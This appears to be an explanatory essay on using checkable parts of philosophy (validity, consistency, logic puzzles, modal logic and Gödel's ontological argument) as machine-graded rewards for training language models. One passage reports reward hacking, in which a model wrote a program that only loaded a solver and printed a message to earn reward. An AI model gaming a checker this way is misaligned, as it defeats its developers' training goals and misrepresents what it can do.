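# Formalizable parts of philosophy as sources of machine-checkable reward

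## Why philosophy is hard to reward and which parts a computer can check

Some philosophical work is exact enough for a computer to check. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, or show that a list of principles is inconsistent. Given a description of a situation, it can also calculate which act a rule for rational choice recommends, or which probabilities a rule assigns. AI developers now train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on problems whose answers a program can grade. So far these problems come mostly from mathematics and computer code, but developers could add parts of philosophy if a program can grade them too.

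How much that would achieve is debatable. Philosophers spend much of their time on whether premises are true and whether concepts are well drawn, and no program settles either question. This is urgent for people who expect AI systems to advise on or make decisions with philosophical content. As Joe Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, those systems will face questions that humans cannot answer for them.

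### How a checker trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the score by checking the answer, without a human or learned judge. Any such program is a checker, whether it compares two numbers or verifies a long proof.

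He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, set out the loop. The procedure samples a question $Q$, which comes with its own verifier $V$. The model generates a group of candidate answers $a_1, \ldots, a_G$. The verifier scores each one,

$$r_i = V(a_i),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. An update to the model's parameters then raises the probability of the answers that scored 1 and lowers that of the rest.

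One of their tasks presents a four-by-four grid of numbers and asks for the route with the smallest total from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The checker computes the smallest total (24 in their sample grid, along the left edge and the bottom row) and compares it with the number in the model's answer. It does not grade the reasoning, so a model that reaches 24 through a mistaken argument earns the same reward of 1 as a model that argues well. This is a minor problem with grids but a larger one with questions like "is this argument valid?", where a random guess between yes and no is right half the time.

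DAPO, the training recipe that He and colleagues used, scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, and the right answers get a weight of about +1.7 against −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison and DAPO skips the question. So a checker is only useful with questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. He and colleagues had a language model write the tasks and their checkers, starting from around 100 keywords, and ended up with 418 kinds of task. In choosing the keywords, they removed topics that did not suit rule-based checking. Most of philosophy would presumably be removed at that stage, since nobody has a rule that returns 1 or 0 for an essay on, for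 example, whether it is possible to wrong the dead.

For essays, developers usually turn to a reward model. People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second neural network learns from many such choices to give every answer $a$ a score $R(a)$, fitted so that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

The network can then score any text on any subject, which no checker can do. But the score is an estimate of raters' approval, so training against it produces answers that raters approve of. Those answers are good only to the extent that raters can recognize good answers.

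### The signal that philosophy lacks

Mathematics has the strictest checkers of any field, and AI systems now settle famous open problems in it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The company wrote out the full result in Lean, a language and program for checking proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recorded both the next day.

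Work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, gives an idea of how fast AI is advancing in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite family of points, all lie on one line. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of the company's model Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the Lean community certified it a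 day later. The check settles whether the hypothesis has been proved, but does little to explain why it is true.

Philosophers rarely settle arguments as conclusively as mathematicians do, so the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, called philosophy in a sense the opposite of mathematics. In mathematics, a proof settles any debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Dai compares this to NP, the class of computational problems whose solutions are quick to verify even when they are hard to find. In philosophy, each argument invites a counterargument, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough. Dai compares this to a machine that may keep editing its output forever. If the machine works, it eventually reaches the right answer and stops editing, but an observer looking at the output on a given day can't tell whether it has done so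 yet.

In a rough model of what philosophers do, they propose arguments, evaluate existing ones, and use both activities to revise how they will propose and evaluate in future. These revisions happen out of sight. A developer might hope to train only the evaluating part and then search for the arguments that score best. Dai grants that this could work, but nobody could be confident of it without a better understanding of what philosophy is. The other two parts look very hard to learn from data, because there are too few examples of good new ideas and no record of the hidden revisions.

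*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) turned this into a checklist by comparing philosophy with human hands, which image generators had trouble drawing. Good training data on philosophy is scarce, much of what is called philosophy is unhelpful, and philosophy makes up a small share of all training data. The same was true of hands, but developers could photograph more of them and understood their anatomy, and anyone can spot a sixth finger. Dai found no such remedy for philosophy. Image generators later got much better at hands, as Dai acknowledged under the post, but this hardly counts against the argument, since feedback on hands is quick and easy to get. Dai fears that technology will keep advancing faster than the wisdom to handle it. In a June 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai was still discussing whether leading models must be less competent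 at philosophy than at coding, mathematics and science.

A commenter on the 2024 post asked why the existing literature and human evaluation would not be enough by default. The commenter conceded that human evaluation tends to reward philosophy that merely looks good, but saw this as one instance of a general problem with training on human approval that deserved no special attention in philosophy. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) thought philosophers should get feedback from reality, by building companies and institutions and finding out where their ideas fail. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify. Running a company may well improve a person's judgement, but it is hard to see which of its results would bear on, say, whether anyone has free will. The results also arrive far too slowly to grade thousands of answers.

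The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, accepting in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophical answers are mostly unverifiable but denying that this prevents AI from doing philosophy well. People know plenty of things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago looking old. Evolution never selected people for true philosophical beliefs, yet they gained some philosophical ability along with general intelligence. Readers can also recognise better philosophy than they can write, so they could grade models somewhat above their own level. Bentham's Bulldog sees perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, though these are one person's impressions. Bentham's Bulldog also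 acknowledges a weakness in the argument, that better reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more coherent without correcting wrong starting points.

The analogy with evolution shows that an ability can appear without direct reward. Whether this happens in language models is an empirical question that depends on transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Dai's argument concerns philosophy as a whole, but a philosophical dispute usually includes some steps that can be settled the way mathematical disputes are.

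### Validity, soundness and consistency

Take a short argument about free will:

1. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have acted otherwise than they did.
2. People are morally responsible only if they could have acted otherwise.
3. Determinism is true.
4. Therefore, people are not morally responsible.

Let $D$ stand for "determinism is true", $A$ for "people could have acted otherwise" and $R$ for "people are morally responsible". The arrow $\to$ means "if … then" and $\neg$ means "not". The premises are then $D \to \neg A$, $R \to A$ and $D$, and the conclusion is $\neg R$.

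An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The three letters can be true or false in eight combinations. Only one makes all three premises true ($D$ true, $A$ false, $R$ false), and the conclusion is also true there, so the argument is valid. Replacing "only if" with "if" in the second premise turns it into $A \to R$. The altered argument is invalid because when $D$ is true, $A$ is false and $R$ is true, all the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Such a combination is called a countermodel.

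A sound argument is valid and has true premises. Whether the free-will argument is sound depends partly on physics and partly on what responsibility requires, and the eight-row table contains no information about either.

A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together. The three premises are consistent, as the row just mentioned shows. If we add the common belief that people are responsible, $R$, no row makes all four statements true. Removing any one of the four makes the rest consistent, and philosophers have defended each option. Hard determinists reject responsibility, and libertarians (in the sense the word has in this debate) reject determinism. Compatibilists, who hold that responsibility can coexist with determinism, reject one of the two conditional premises. Logic shows that at least one of the four statements is false, but it doesn't determine which.

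### Proof assistants, provers and model finders

Eight rows fit on a napkin. Longer arguments, and arguments with words like "all", "some" and "necessarily", need software.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, takes a statement and a formal proof written by a person or an AI model, and accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. A small central program, the kernel, does this checking. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the proof through three separately written kernels. The auditors searched for "sorry", the keyword that marks a gap in a Lean proof, and found none. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces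 and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. The kernels could not check this, since they would also have accepted a correct proof about Banach spaces.

A kernel cannot do that last check, because somebody has to compare the formula with what people meant by the problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed. Having the statement before the proof matters for training, because a model rewarded for proving statements it worded itself can word them so that they are easy to prove.

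An automated prover searches for a proof by itself. Many provers work by refutation, adding the denial of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a contradiction. In the free-will argument, the denial of the conclusion is $R$. The prover derives $\neg A$ from $D$ and $D \to \neg A$, and $A$ from $R$ and $R \to A$. These contradict each other, so the argument is valid.

Unlike a prover, a model finder searches for a situation in which every statement on a list is true. If it finds one, the list is consistent. If the list consists of an argument's premises and the denial of its conclusion, that situation is a countermodel, which shows that the argument is invalid. People often run a prover and a model finder side by side, since each can succeed where the other fails. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide validity for every argument in first-order logic,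 the standard logic of "all" and "some", so sometimes both will run out of time without a verdict. He et al. gave a reward of 0 whenever a checker crashed. Doing the same for timeouts would penalize a language model for correct answers that the checker was too weak to confirm.

In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language so exact that two philosophers could settle a dispute by calculating who was right. Software can now check arguments that someone has put into symbols, including Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

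### Six abilities

Philosophical competence is the ability to reach well-supported answers to philosophical questions. It includes much more than calculation, and we can distinguish six abilities within it using the free-will argument alone.

| Ability | In the free-will argument | What a program can grade |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving conclusions | Getting from the three premises to the denial of responsibility | The whole derivation |
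| Finding inconsistencies | Seeing that the premises clash with the belief that people are responsible | The clash, and whether a proposed repair removes it |
| Translating prose into formulas | Writing "only if" as $R \to A$ and not as $A \to R$ | Agreement with a translation that a person has already approved |
| Judging premises | Deciding whether responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise | Nothing directly |
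| Choosing between rival theories | Deciding which of the four statements to give up | What follows from each choice |
| Revising concepts | Asking what "could have acted otherwise" means | What follows from a proposed revision |

In mathematics, too, a derivation can be correct without being worthwhile. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean can check only whether it is correct. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting. Mathematicians can accept this because a correct proof that answers a question they already care about is worth having regardless of its other qualities, whereas a valid argument about free will is worth much less if nobody believes its premises.

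Revising concepts is the least familiar item in the table and perhaps the most characteristic of philosophy. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats drawing conceptual boundaries as the work that founds a field such as physics, after which physicists can mostly get on without philosophy. The free-will debate offers a smaller example. Some compatibilists say that "could have acted otherwise" has two meanings. It may mean that a different act was possible given the whole past and the laws of nature ($A_1$), or that the person would have acted differently had they chosen to ($A_2$). Determinism ($D$) rules out $A_1$, they say, while responsibility ($R$) requires only $A_2$. The argument from determinism to the denial of responsibility is valid when one letter stands for both meanings. With two letters, the premises become $D \to \neg A_1$, $R \to A_2$ and $D$,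 and a model finder shows that the argument is invalid by returning a countermodel with $D$, $A_2$ and $R$ true and $A_1$ false. A program can confirm both verdicts, but somebody had to think of splitting the letter before there was a second version to test, and the program cannot grade whether $A_2$ captures what responsibility requires.

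## Logic problems that a program can generate and grade

Training a model takes thousands of problems, more than anyone would want to write and solve by hand. In logic, a short program can generate the problems, work out the answers and grade the replies.

### A puzzle worked in full

The logician Raymond Smullyan popularized one family of such problems, set on an island where everyone is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. For example, islander A says that B is a knave, and B says that the two of them are of the same type. The solver must work out which type each one is.

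Let $a$ stand for "A is a knight" and $b$ for "B is a knight". Since knights speak truly and knaves falsely, an islander is a knight exactly when their statement is true. With $\leftrightarrow$ for "exactly when", the puzzle becomes

$$a \leftrightarrow \neg b, \qquad b \leftrightarrow (a \leftrightarrow b).$$

There are four combinations to try.

| A | B | "B is a knave" (A) | "We are the same type" (B) | Possible? |
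|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No: A is a knight and has lied |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No: B is a knight and has lied |
| Knave | Knave | True | True | No: both are knaves and have told the truth |

So A is a knight and B is a knave. A generator can produce such puzzles by drawing a random statement for each islander, trying every combination of knights and knaves, and discarding the puzzle unless exactly one combination fits. If A and B each said that the other was a knight, for example, they could both be knights or both be knaves, so the puzzle would have no single answer to grade against.

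*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes a version with two islanders whose statements can nest "and", "or", "not" and "if". The generator also varies the names and vocabulary, so some islands have heroes and villains. A reply counts as correct only if it identifies both islanders' types, which a random guess does one time in four. The puzzles in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) have up to eight characters, and with eight, a random guess is right only one time in 256.

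Another method starts from the answer. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pick a conclusion such as "Alice is a mammal" and add premises that imply it: Alice has fur, Alice is a vertebrate, and any vertebrate with fur is a mammal. They then add premises to derive each of these, and repeat until the proof is as deep as they want. They build four such proofs, then break three of them by removing or reversing one premise in each. The model has to say which of the four conclusions still follows. The real problems use invented words in place of "mammal", so knowing about animals doesn't help. No solver has to find the answer, because the generator built the proofs itself.

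For *PuzzleClone*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned 86 existing puzzles into templates by hand. A program then varied the names, numbers and conditions to produce 83,657 distinct puzzles, and solvers such as Z3, which finds values that satisfy a list of constraints, computed the answers. To catch mistakes in the templates, the program also had to reproduce each original puzzle and arrive at its known answer.

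### Why a grader needs three verdicts

Knights and knaves belongs to propositional logic, which deals with whole statements and words like "and", "or", "not" and "if". With $n$ letters, each standing for a statement, there are $2^n$ combinations of true and false. With 300 letters, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, though good solvers skip most of them. The number is always finite, so a program that works through the combinations will stop with the right verdict if it has enough time.

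First-order logic adds "all" and "some", and with them the possibility of infinitely many objects. Here is an argument about events:

1. Every event has a cause, which is itself an event.
2. Whatever causes a cause of an event also causes that event.
3. Therefore, some event causes itself.

The argument is invalid, because the causes could go back forever without a circle. But a countermodel has to contain infinitely many events. If there were only finitely many, anyone tracing the causes backwards would eventually reach an event they had already passed, and by the second premise that event would cause itself. A model finder that tries one event, then two, then three will therefore never succeed, and a prover may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. People who have heard of infinite regress can see at once that the argument is invalid.

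Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order argument has a proof, so a systematic prover will eventually find it. Church and Turing's result rules out a similar guarantee for invalid arguments. If a prover has run for an hour without a verdict, there is in general no way to tell whether it will finish in another minute or run forever. A grader for first-order problems therefore needs three verdicts: proved, refuted by a countermodel, and unknown.

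If the grader returns "unknown", it is sensible to leave the question out of training, which DAPO does anyway if every answer gets the same reward. A developer can also ask the model for a proof or a finite countermodel along with its verdict. Either is usually much easier to check than to find, and the grader then doesn't have to search for one.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) generates and grades problems based on mathematical theorems. The procedure deletes one of a theorem's hypotheses and asks for an example that meets the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion. A short program, fixed before training starts, tests the example. Deleting one hypothesis at a time gave 18,262 candidate problems, but a theorem may remain true without one of its hypotheses, so a candidate was used only after a language model had found a counterexample that passed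 the test. Asking for a counterexample also makes random guessing ineffective, since a model can guess "no" when asked "is this argument valid?" but is unlikely to guess a working counterexample.

In many logic datasets, "unknown" also means that the given facts settle neither a statement $P$ nor its denial. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a case for $P$, a case for $\neg P$ and a case for "unknown" before answering. Lean checks the proofs of $P$ and $\neg P$, and the model earns reward for each part separately, so a good proof can earn some reward even when the final answer is wrong. The case for "unknown" has no proof to check, and its reward depends on the dataset's label. Two situations in which the facts hold, one where $P$ is true and one where it is false, would confirm that label, but failed attempts to prove $P$ and $\neg P$ would not. On six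 logic benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 1.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model.

A reward can also make it worthwhile for a model to admit that it doesn't know. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer. If the penalty is $-1-\varepsilon$, tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question earns on average

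$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1-\varepsilon) = -\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

which is worse than abstaining. The model does best to answer only when it is a little more than 50% likely to be right.

### What models learn from the puzzles

For *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 kinds of task, including Sudoku, ciphers and a relative of knights and knaves called Web of Lies. They capped the difficulty at the level where DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini, two strong reasoning models of the time, still solved some puzzles within ten attempts. They then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion parameters on about 16,000 easier puzzles and one with 32 billion on about 33,000 harder ones. They used GRPO, the group-comparison method that DAPO builds on, with some of DAPO's refinements. A reply earned 1 if its format and answer were both right, and 0 otherwise.

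On new puzzles of the same kinds, the smaller model's score rose from 2.8% to 44.4% and the larger model's from 1.6% to 52.9%. Both also improved at mathematics, although the only mathematics problems in their training were some arithmetic puzzles. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, the smaller model's score rose from 0.3% to 10.0% and the larger model's from 4.5% to 19.6%.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because both models started as base models, trained to continue text but not to answer questions. Alibaba's own question-answering versions of the same models scored 6.3% and 10.0% on AIME. On MATH 500, a broader set of competition problems, Alibaba's version of the smaller model scored higher than the puzzle-trained one, 76.4% to 71.8%.

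For a fairer test, Liu and colleagues trained the larger model on mathematics and code, with and without puzzles, for the same number of steps. Adding puzzles raised its score from 18.5% to 28.6% on BBEH, a set of very hard reasoning tasks that resemble puzzles. The gains were smaller on graduate-level science questions (55.2% to 57.5%) and on AIME (34.5% to 35.8%).

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, released more than 100 generators with checkers, which can produce new problems for as long as training lasts. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, also using GRPO, on one category of problem at a time and tested it on others. Training on logic raised its score from 11.6% to 24.9% on a category they call cognition and from 19.8% to 28.9% on problems about graphs (networks of points and links), but lowered its score on games from 8.4% to 7.6%. They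 also report a gain of 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, from training on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems rather than logic. The same kind of training raised the MATH score of a Llama model of similar size by only 1.1 points.

He and colleagues used a language model to write 418 kinds of task and started training from a Qwen model that could already answer questions. They report that its score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.9% to 75.2% on BBH, an easier predecessor of BBEH. They also found that Liu and colleagues had understated the starting model's BBH score because of a fault in reading its answers. With the corrected score, SynLogic's smaller model is only 0.6 points ahead of the starting model.

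Three of these projects tested their models on AIME 2024:

| Puzzles from | Model before training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 4.5 | 19.6 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, question-answering | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, question-answering | 13.3 | 16.7 |

The last two rows start from the same model, but its score before training is 9.8% in one and 13.3% in the other, and Liu and colleagues report 6.3%. These differences are about as large as the gains from training. AIME has only 30 problems, so Xiong and colleagues' improvement amounts to one problem. Some of their original puzzles also came from mathematics competitions. All four rows show an improvement, which is some evidence that puzzles help, but the exact figures are unreliable.

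The best evidence so far comes from Wang and colleagues, who varied the range of logical terms in the training problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. With problems that used only "if … then", the average score rose from 49.4% to about 52% and then levelled off. When the problems also included "and", "or", "not" and "for all", it reached 60.1% and was still rising when training ended. After about 100 steps, the richer problems had raised the score by 6.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the simpler ones. This is encouraging for training on philosophical arguments, which are full of "all", "not" and "or". However, all eight benchmarks have answers that a program can grade, so they don't measure whether the training improves essays.

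Rich logic is expensive to learn. Wang and colleagues measured how many training steps $T$ a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on proofs up to depth $D$, and found

$$T \propto D^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ rising from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubles the cost in the simplest logic but multiplies it by six in the richest. The trained models could also handle proofs somewhat deeper than those they had practised on, but at about three times the depth they did no better than chance.

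The highest scores come from models that leave the search to a solver. Sun and Meel trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to write short programs for Z3 and four similar tools. The training problems test consistency. Each is a story made from propositional formulas, and the question is whether all the constraints can be met together. Training raised the model's score on problems of this kind from 14.1% to 97.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.0%. The starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing because the grader could parse fewer than a fifth of the original model's replies. On other kinds of puzzle, the model rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, still behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. Its performance in mathematics hardly changed, going from 208 to 212 correct answers in 240 attempts on AIME 2025.

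Part of the reward was for writing a formula that a solver confirmed was equivalent to the one behind the story. When Sun and Meel removed this part, the model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which earned the small reward for using a solver without errors. A proof checker can also leave gaps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) warns that a reply may contain only verified formal steps and still be faulty as a whole.

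### The same argument in two logics

All of these puzzles take a logic for granted, and for most of them the choice is uncontroversial. It becomes controversial in arguments about what is possible or necessary, which are common in metaphysics. Modal logic adds two symbols for them: $\Diamond p$ for "possibly $p$" and $\Box p$ for "necessarily $p$". Take the principle that whatever is possible is necessarily possible:

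$$\Diamond p \to \Box \Diamond p.$$

Whether this is valid depends on which modal logic the grader uses.

Logicians interpret the symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are accessible from others, meaning they count as possible from there. "Possibly $p$" is true at a world if $p$ is true at one or more worlds accessible from it, and "necessarily $p$" is true if $p$ is true at every world accessible from it. The logics differ in their rules for accessibility. In S4, every world is accessible from itself, and any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. S5 also requires accessibility to run both ways.

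The principle holds in S5. Suppose $\Diamond p$ is true at a world $w$, so that $p$ is true at some world $v$ accessible from $w$. Let $u$ be any world accessible from $w$. Accessibility in S5 is symmetric, so $w$ is accessible from $u$. It is also transitive, so $v$ is accessible from $u$, which makes $\Diamond p$ true at $u$. Since this holds for every such $u$, $\Box\Diamond p$ is true at $w$.

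In S4, two worlds are enough for a countermodel to $\Diamond p \to \Box\Diamond p$. Let $p$ be true at $w$ and false at $v$. Both worlds are accessible from $w$, but only $v$ is accessible from $v$. This relation is reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires. At $w$, $\Diamond p$ is true because $p$ is true at $w$ and $w$ is accessible from itself. At $v$, $\Diamond p$ is false because $p$ is false at the only accessible world. Since $v$ is accessible from $w$, $\Box\Diamond p$ is false at $w$.

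The countermodel makes sense if the worlds are moments and "possibly" means "now or later". Let $w$ be today, $v$ tomorrow, and $p$ "the vase is intact". If someone smashes the vase tonight and nobody ever repairs it, "the vase is intact now or later" is true today but false tomorrow.

Many philosophers use S5 for metaphysical necessity, which concerns how things could have been at all. Nathan Salmon rejected even S4. He argued that a wooden table could have been made from slightly different wood, but not from completely different wood. Under S4, whatever is possibly possible is possible, so a long enough chain of small changes would make completely different wood possible. A program can work out the consequences of S4 and S5, but not which of them describes metaphysical necessity.

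Naming the logic in the question at least keeps a grader from penalizing a model for choosing the wrong one. Questions could also ask for the weakest logic in which an argument is valid, which would train models to notice what the argument assumes. A program can always determine whether a propositional modal argument is valid in S4 or S5, just as it can always check an answer to a knights-and-knaves puzzle.

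### Whether to settle on one logic

Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, argue that proof-checking software should let users choose the logic. In their approach, LogiKEy, users define a logic inside a proof assistant and then build theories on top of it. In the code for their modal logic, three axioms govern the accessibility relation, and deleting the symmetry axiom turns S5 into S4. Users can compare or swap logics while keeping the same provers and model finders.

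They contrast this with "logical imperialism", the practice of building a large library of proofs on a single logic that few users question. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, assumes classical logic throughout, including the law that every statement is either true or false. Some philosophers reject this law for statements about the future, such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow". Once thousands of proofs in a library use the law, rebuilding the library without it takes a lot of work.

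Other assumptions are harder to notice. Some libraries define 1/0 as 0, so that division always gives a result. It then becomes a theorem that there is a number equal to 1/0, and also that there is a single number to which every division by zero is equal. Benzmüller and colleagues concede that the convention is useful. The rule

$$\frac{x+y}{z} = \frac{x}{z} + \frac{y}{z}$$

holds without a special case for $z = 0$, which makes automatic proofs simpler. They don't want to abolish such conventions, only to keep them visible and open to revision. Their worry is that future users, including AI systems, will take them for established mathematics. Training could make this worse, since a checker built on such a library gives full reward to a proof that relies on 1/0 = 0.

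A hidden assumption like this can decide a philosophical question. In standard first-order logic every name refers to something, so anyone who introduces the name "Zeus" can prove that something is identical to Zeus. Free logics don't make this assumption, and Benzmüller and colleagues point out that users can define them within the same proof assistant.

A possible reply is that philosophers should agree on one foundation rich enough for everyone. The most developed candidate is Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*. It distinguishes two ways an object can have a property. Ordinary objects exemplify their properties, as a ball exemplifies being round. Abstract objects can also encode properties, which belong to what they are. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective, although no detective by that name ever lived. Zalta has used this distinction to reconstruct numbers,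 Platonic forms, possible worlds and fictional characters in a single system. Such a system makes results easier to combine, because theorems about numbers and theorems about possible worlds rest on the same axioms.

Benzmüller and colleagues have two answers. First, a system as rich as Zalta's comes with many commitments, and philosophers who reject its distinction between encoding and exemplifying would constantly have to work against it. Second, even a good foundation needs examination from outside. When Kirchner defined Zalta's system inside Isabelle, the work exposed a known paradox that had returned unnoticed, and the system was then corrected.

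The second answer is more convincing, but it doesn't show that a single foundation is a bad idea, since the outcome was a better single foundation. LogiKEy also has a fixed foundation for now, Isabelle's classical higher-order logic, in which users define all the other logics. Benzmüller and colleagues say they chose it for practical reasons, mainly its good automation, and that another could replace it. They also accept that one standard logic may be best for much industrial work. The case for a choice of logics is stronger in philosophy training, because a model that earns reward in only one logic gets no practice in recognising when an argument depends on that logic.

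## How the ontological argument was checked by machine

The philosophical argument studied most closely with computers is probably the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. Anselm of Canterbury gave the first well-known example in the eleventh century, and Descartes and Leibniz gave others. Kurt Gödel worked for decades on a version in modal logic. In spring 1970 he showed a short sketch to the logician Dana Scott and asked him to keep it confidential. But Scott mentioned a slightly modified version in a seminar, and word spread quickly. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) describes these events.

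### The axioms

The argument's one undefined notion is that of a positive property, roughly one that a perfect being should have. Write $P(\varphi)$ for "$\varphi$ is positive" and $\neg\varphi$ for the property of lacking $\varphi$. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", $\land$ means "and", and $\equiv$ marks a definition. Scott's version has five axioms and three definitions.

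| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | $P(\neg\varphi) \leftrightarrow \neg P(\varphi)$ | Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive |
| Axiom 2 | $P(\varphi) \land \Box\forall x(\varphi x \to \psi x) \to P(\psi)$ | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive |
| Definition 1 | $Gx \equiv \forall\varphi(P(\varphi) \to \varphi x)$ | A God-like being has every positive property |
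| Axiom 3 | $P(G)$ | Being God-like is positive |
| Axiom 4 | $P(\varphi) \to \Box P(\varphi)$ | Positive properties are necessarily positive |
| Definition 2 | $\varphi \text{ ess } x \equiv \varphi x \land \forall\psi(\psi x \to \Box\forall y(\varphi y \to \psi y))$ | An essence of $x$ is a property of $x$ that necessarily implies all of $x$'s properties |
| Definition 3 | $NE\,x \equiv \forall\varphi(\varphi \text{ ess } x \to \Box\exists y\,\varphi y)$ | Something exists necessarily if, necessarily, something has each of its essences |
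| Axiom 5 | $P(NE)$ | Necessary existence is positive |

Axiom 1 is harder to accept than some of the others because it requires that, for every property, either the property or its negation is positive. For example, either being left-handed or not being left-handed has to be positive.

### The proof

The first theorem is that something could have any given positive property:

$$P(\varphi) \to \Diamond\exists x\,\varphi x.$$

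Suppose $\varphi$ is positive but nothing could have it. Then "whatever has $\varphi$ has $\psi$" is necessarily true for any $\psi$, because there could be no exception. In particular, $\varphi$ necessarily implies $\neg\varphi$. By Axiom 2, $\neg\varphi$ is then positive too, which contradicts Axiom 1. So for every positive property, it is possible that something has it. By Axiom 3, being God-like is positive, so a God-like being is possible. Critics of Anselm had complained that his argument simply assumes this possibility.

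The second theorem is that being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose $x$ is God-like and has a property $\psi$. If $\psi$ were not positive, $\neg\psi$ would be positive by Axiom 1, and $x$ would have $\neg\psi$ as well, which is impossible. So $\psi$ is positive, and by Axiom 4 it is positive at every accessible world. Anything God-like at those worlds therefore has $\psi$.

By Axiom 5, a God-like being also has necessary existence. Since being God-like is one of its essences, there must be a God-like being at every accessible world. So at any world,

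$$\exists x\,Gx \to \Box\exists x\,Gx.$$

The last step is to get from "possibly" to "necessarily". A God-like being is possible at any world $w$, so one exists at some world $v$ accessible from $w$. By the formula above, one exists at every world accessible from $v$. If accessibility runs both ways, $w$ is one of these worlds, so a God-like being exists at $w$. Applying the formula again at $w$ gives the conclusion, $\Box\exists x\,Gx$.

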